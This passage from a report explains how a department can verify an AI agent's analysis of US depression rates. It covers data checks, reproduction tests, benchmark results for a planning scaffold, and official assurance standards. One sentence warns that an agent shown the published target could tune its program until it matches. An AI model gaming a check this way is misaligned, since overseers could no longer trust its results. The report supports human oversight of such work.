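The same count exposes the subtler mistake of requiring answers to all ten questions in the depression file. The tenth question asks how much difficulty the symptoms cause, and its column name starts with the same letters as the other nine. CDC asked it only of people who reported a symptom, so just 4,160 people have a usable answer. An agent that required it would drop the people without symptoms and keep nearly everyone with depression, raising the unweighted depression rate from a true 12% to about 16%.

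The reviewer should also check the range of values in each column. Each symptom scores 0 to 3, so a maximum of 9 means the agent left in the codes for refusals and "don't know". Checking the total score would miss most of these cases, because valid totals range from 0 to 27.

The denominator shows whether the agent used survey weights. It should be the sum of the weights, which is roughly the adult population of more than 200 million. If it is about 5,500, the agent counted respondents instead. If the agent used the interview weight by mistake, the error is harder to spot because the sum would still be large. It would be perhaps a quarter too low, because about a quarter of the people interviewed had no examination. A safer check is to search the program for the name of the examination weight, which is WTMEC2YR in CDC's codebook for 2017–2018.

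These checks do not show whether the agent chose the right definition of depression. The evidence for them comes from known failures rather than from trials that measured how many errors they catch. In the Data Agent Benchmark's sales data, for example, stray spaces made a join drop rows without warning, and counting the rows before and after the join would have revealed the loss.

### The code

Someone other than the agent should rerun the agent's program in a new session, on a fresh copy of the original data. This catches a reported number that the program doesn't produce, and a result that depends on a step the agent ran earlier and left out of the final version. It also reveals whether the agent changed the data along the way. It doesn't catch a mistake in the program, because the rerun will give the same wrong number.

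To check the agent's program, the department needs a case with a known answer, and one exists for the same age group. *Prevalence of Depression Among Adults Aged 20 and Over* (Brody, Pratt and Hughes, 2018) reports rates for 2013–2016 of 8.1% overall, 10.4% for women and 5.5% for men. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of CDC that runs the survey, has published its Stata program for reproducing these figures. There are also versions in R and two other languages, and NCHS lists the data files they need. If the agent's program returns 10.4% for women and 5.5% for men when run on the 2013–2016 files, it probably uses the right survey weight, scoring and age limit.

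A person should run this test without showing the agent the result, because the agent could otherwise adjust its program until it produces 10.4%. The test does not detect changes between the two editions of the survey, such as a renamed column.

If the program fails the test, the agent may not be at fault. In 2016, Nick Brown, then a doctoral student, tried to reproduce a published study of depression that used an earlier edition of NHANES. Some of the study's variables seemed to be missing from the public files or coded differently from the published description. The department is in a better position than Brown was, because NCHS published its program along with the numbers.

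### The result

Comparing an agent's results with published figures is useful only if both cover the same people. If the agent returns 16.0% and 10.1%, its results exactly match the published totals for 2021–2023, and a hurried reviewer could treat them as confirmed without noticing that they cover the wrong age range.

Brody and Hughes give rates for age groups that lie entirely within the public file, though not for all adults. When the reviewer limits the agent's program to ages 20 to 39, it should return 19.0% for women and 14.3% for men. For everyone aged 60 and over, it should return 8.7%. The published rates and the program's results come from the same respondents, so sampling error can't explain a difference between them. If the program counted blanks as zeros, it would return about 16.5% instead of 19.0% for the younger women.

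The department can also work out roughly what the total for adults should be by taking the teenagers out of the published rate. If t is the share of the population aged 12 and over who are 12 to 19, then

adult rate = (published rate − t × teenage rate) / (1 − t)

In the United States, t is about 12%. The published rates for teenagers are 26.5% for girls and 12.2% for boys, so the formula gives about 14.6% for women and 9.8% for men. Counting the blanks as zeros would reduce the figure for women to 12.7%, which is too low.

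Here is how the checks apply to the mistakes an agent is likely to make on this query:

| Mistake | What exposes it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No survey weight | Denominator of about 5,500 instead of over 200 million | Comparison with published rates, if weighting happens to change little |
| Interview weight instead of examination weight | Name of the weight in the program | A glance at the size of the denominator |
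| Published rates for ages 12 and over | Written target quantity | Comparison with the published total, which matches |
| 18- and 19-year-olds included | Lowest age in the selected rows | Comparison with published rates for ages 20 to 39 |
| Refusals and "don't know" scored as 7 and 9 | Highest value in each symptom column | Range of the total score |
| Blank questionnaires scored as zero | Row count after exclusions | Highest value in each symptom column |

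A missing weight is the mistake a comparison is least certain to catch. Brody and Hughes don't give an unweighted rate, so their report doesn't show how far off an unweighted answer would be. Checking the denominator reveals a missing weight whatever the size of the error.

Next, the department needs to know how uncertain the result is. NCHS advises analysts to calculate the sampling error of every survey estimate, and recommends Taylor series linearization, which accounts for the survey's design. The ordinary formula for a percentage's confidence interval would usually give too narrow a range, because NHANES picks people in clusters and neighbours tend to be alike.

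The 2013–2016 figures show how this affects the decision. The standard errors in the report's data tables, from NCHS, are 0.6 points for women and 0.4 for men. The gap between the sexes is 4.9 points. If we treat the two estimates as unrelated, its standard error is

√(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.7 points

The 95% interval for the gap is about 3.5 to 6.3 points, entirely above the department's threshold of 3. But those figures pool four years of data. With half as many people, the standard error would grow by a factor of about 1.4, and the interval would run from 2.9 to 6.9, just wide enough to include gaps below the threshold.

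The last check on the result is to repeat the analysis with other choices a careful analyst could have made. In an older edition of its codebook, CDC tells researchers to pay special attention to people who skipped questions. The analyst should try both dropping these people and estimating their missing answers, and see whether the gap stays above 3 points each time. Few people skipped only some of the questions, so the choice probably makes little difference.

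The roughly 13% who answered nothing matter more. If 12% of those who answered have depression and 20% of those who didn't answer do, the true rate is 13%. The department can't determine from this file whether that is so. It can only decide whether its plan would still work if it were. Varying the choices also can't reveal a choice that nobody thought of, though in the share-trading experiment it would have revealed the choice between counting shares and counting dollars.

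### An independent analysis

The check that takes the most work is to have a second analyst answer the question without seeing the agent's number or code. The analyst gets a written description of the target quantity, the data and the documentation. If the two answers differ, comparing the programs will usually show why, and the size of the difference is often a clue. For example, if one answer is about an eighth below the other, blank questionnaires may be the cause.

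An independent analysis can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a test for. It is important to hide the agent's answer from the second analyst because people are easily swayed by it, as the coin-flip experiment showed. The check fails if the mistake is in something both analysts rely on, such as a misleading codebook or the written target itself. Using a second agent costs less than hiring a person but is a weaker check, because language models often make the same mistakes as each other.

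### A test of planning and verification

Software can do some of this checking. In 2026, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether agents notice problems when preparing raw data for analysis (*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*). They built 33 tasks from ten groups of datasets, each with known traps, on subjects such as river flow, food inspections and share prices.

In one file, each cell lists all the companies in the S&P 500 on a given date. An agent that read only the first name in each cell would return a normal-looking table that left out nearly the whole index. An attempt passes only if the data are right and the agent warns the user about the trap.

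Chen and Arifuzzaman then wrapped the agent in a procedure called PRVR, for Plan, Run, Verify and Resolve. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the request and writes a short plan with the goals, the likely files and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. The agent does the work, and may depart from the plan if the data contradict it.
3. The model reads the finished answer, and a separate program checks the format of the files.
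4. If something is wrong, the model sends the work back with corrections or refers it to a person.

They compared the results on 39 combinations of task and instructions, with three attempts at each:

| Set-up | Average score | Traps reported | Attempts passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 74% | 46% | 0.32 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with PRVR | 0.90 | 90% | 62% | 0.37 million |
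| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 85% | 67% | 0.50 million |

The share of attempts that didn't pass fell from 54% to 38%. An attempt can also fail because of a missing warning or a badly formatted answer, so this share isn't an error rate. Haiku with PRVR had a higher average score than the larger Sonnet but passed slightly less often, so which one did better depends on whether partial credit is useful. A department that needs a correct table with the right warnings would care more about the pass rate.

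Haiku still missed about a quarter of the traps that the request didn't mention, although PRVR raised the share it reported from 57% to 74%. It reported 93% of the traps that the request named.

Planning accounted for 57% of the improvement in the score. Another 48% came from accepting answers that the original harness had rejected because the agent wrapped them in an extra layer of formatting, a change unrelated to the quality of the analysis. Checking the answer and trying again contributed only 6%, and tasks on which PRVR did worse subtracted about 10%.

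Whether the models reported a problem also depended on the kind of trap. Without PRVR, the two Claude models almost always reported a problem with units. But when the documentation described the wrong file format, Haiku reported it in 0 of 18 cases and Sonnet in 1 of 19. A reviewer can't rely on an agent to mention that a codebook doesn't match its file, which is another reason to count rows and look at the values.

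PRVR used about 16% more tokens in total, though the average increase per task was 36% and a few tasks needed nearly four times as many. At list prices, Haiku with PRVR cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet. The real saving may be smaller because the PRVR software doesn't yet use the discount for repeated text that the ordinary harness gets.

The full comparison covers only Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a recent model. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from PRVR in smaller tests. The scoring also detects warnings by keyword, so it doesn't measure how well the agent explained the problem.

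### Self-checks, other models and fixed tests

Self-checking was the part of the PRVR procedure that helped least, probably in part because the model reread its answer without running anything on the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest adding some quick tests of the agent's output files to the verification step. Rereading also can't help much if the model still relies on the mistaken assumption behind the error, such as that a questionnaire needs the interview weight.

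The usefulness of a language model's review of an agent's work depends heavily on the standard it applies. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ratings of clinical diagnoses were informative only when they gave the model written medical guidelines. Using their guideline-based method to choose among several diagnoses raised accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%, but more than a fifth of the chosen diagnoses were still wrong.

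Access to the data probably also helps a reviewer. The AI reviewer in Jin and Zhu's audit could run its own queries on each database, and it found most of the known errors. For the depression query, a department could give a second model CDC's guide to weighting and ask whether the program uses the examination weight. This would probably work better than asking whether the analysis looks correct.

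A fixed test, such as a line of code that stops the program if any symptom scores above 3, gives the same result every time, and a good explanation can't change it. This one catches all 74 miscoded entries in the depression file and takes almost no resources to run. But a fixed test catches only the mistakes its writer anticipated. Fixed tests therefore suit known errors, while another model or a person can look for unexpected ones.

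None of these studies compared all three methods on the same analytical queries, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgment. It is sensible to run the fixed tests first, then have another model check the work using written rules and access to the data, and to give little weight to an agent's approval of its own work.

### How many errors remain

Even a good check leaves more errors than people may expect. Suppose 25 out of 100 answers are wrong, and a check catches 60% of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. It removes 15 answers. Of the 85 that remain, 10 are wrong, which is about 12%. In general, if a share e of the answers is wrong and the check catches a share d of those,

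share of accepted answers that are wrong = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

A second check that would also catch 15 of the 25 wrong answers on its own helps less if it catches many of the same ones as the first. If the two checks are independent, the second would catch about 6 of the 10 errors the first missed. If they mostly detect the same kinds of error, the first may already have caught 13 of the second's 15, so the second would catch only 2 of the remaining 10.

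| Checks | Wrong answers left | Answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| One | 10 | 85 | 12% |
| Two, independent | 4 | 79 | 5% |
| Two, with 13 of 15 catches in common | 8 | 83 | 10% |
| Two that catch exactly the same errors | 10 | 85 | 12% |

Bringing the share below 1% would take four independent checks of this quality. Real checks are rarely independent, so a department gains more from checks that work in different ways than from repeating one. Two models that read the same program may both accept the interview weight, but a search for the weight's name and a comparison with published rates don't share that weakness.

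If the check also rejects 10% of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises only slightly, from 12% to 13%. The bigger problem is that a third of the rejected answers are then correct, so people waste time on them and may start to ignore the check.

An organisation won't know that a check catches 60% of errors unless it tests the check with planted mistakes. The AQuA Book describes a British government department that trains its staff with a sabotaged model, and the same exercise could measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 81%. If 25% of answers were wrong at the start, between 6% and 17% of those that pass the check would still be wrong.

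### Official standards

Governments and regulators had rules for checking analysis long before agents existed. The AQuA Book separates verification, checking that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, checking that it suits its purpose. Recalculating the depression rate is verification. Validation would include asking whether a national rate is a sensible basis for dividing a local budget, which none of the tests on the code would cover.

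Its firmest rule is that the analyst must be separate from the assurer, who formally checks the work, even when the analysis is quick or simple. A named individual must also be accountable for each role. An agent's check of its own work therefore can't count as formal assurance, and somebody has to answer for the agent's work as if it were their own.

The book usually treats AI models as black boxes, meaning nobody can easily see how they reach a result. That description fits the language model inside an agent, but the agent writes a program that a reviewer can read line by line, like any other analyst's.

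Following such rules doesn't guarantee a correct result. The book cites England's Department for Education, which made an error in the school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its quality assurance didn't detect. The department then commissioned and published an independent review.

US bank regulators take a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", or critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. It also tells banks to consider the risk that several models will fail together because they share data or assumptions. This is also the problem with checks that miss the same errors.

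However, the guidance isn't binding, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Banks therefore have to decide for themselves which controls an agent needs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two agencies, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) a plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

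A bank could still apply the principles to agents voluntarily, and they agree closely with the checks on the depression query. But the British and American standards are based on professional experience, not on measurements of how many errors each procedure catches. They are a good guide to who should check an analysis and how much checking it needs, but they don't reliably indicate the error rate after those checks.

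### Matching the checks to the decision

The AQuA Book recommends more checking when an error would do more harm, the method is new or complex, or the decision depends on this analysis alone. A rough calculation can help. If r is the chance that the answer is still wrong, d the share of errors that the next check would catch, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of the check, then the check pays for itself if

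r × d × L > c

Suppose there is still a 12% chance that the depression rates are wrong, and a wrong clinic budget would waste $200,000. An independent analysis that catches 60% of errors is worth 0.12 × 0.6 × $200,000, or $14,400, far more than a few days of an analyst's time would cost. If the rates are only for a background slide and a mistake would cost $200 to fix, the same analysis is worth about $14. For the slide, writing down the target, counting the rows and comparing the result with a published figure is enough. Harm to patients is hard to express in dollars, so the formula is better for ruling out excessive checks than for justifying skipped ones.

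The AQuA Book advises analysts who are short of time to deal with the greatest risks first and tell the person who commissioned the work what risks remain. For the depression query, that would mean checking the age range, the weight and the blank questionnaires before anything else.

The department shouldn't use the agent's answer if the agent can't supply its program and sources, because then nobody can tell where the number came from. It also shouldn't use the answer if the program fails the test on the 2013–2016 data and nobody can explain why. If the risk of a serious error stays high after every practical check, the AQuA Book recommends stopping, or transferring the risk. If the organisation has to go ahead anyway, the person who commissioned the work should fully understand the risk.

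Redoing the analysis by hand won't help if the result is too uncertain, either because the interval for the gap between women and men includes the 3-point threshold or because a defensible change of method moves the gap across it. The department then needs more data or another basis for its decision.

The department may also have a safer source for the number. It could use the published rates for each age group to plan its clinics, or have an analyst adapt NCHS's own program to the 2021–2023 files.
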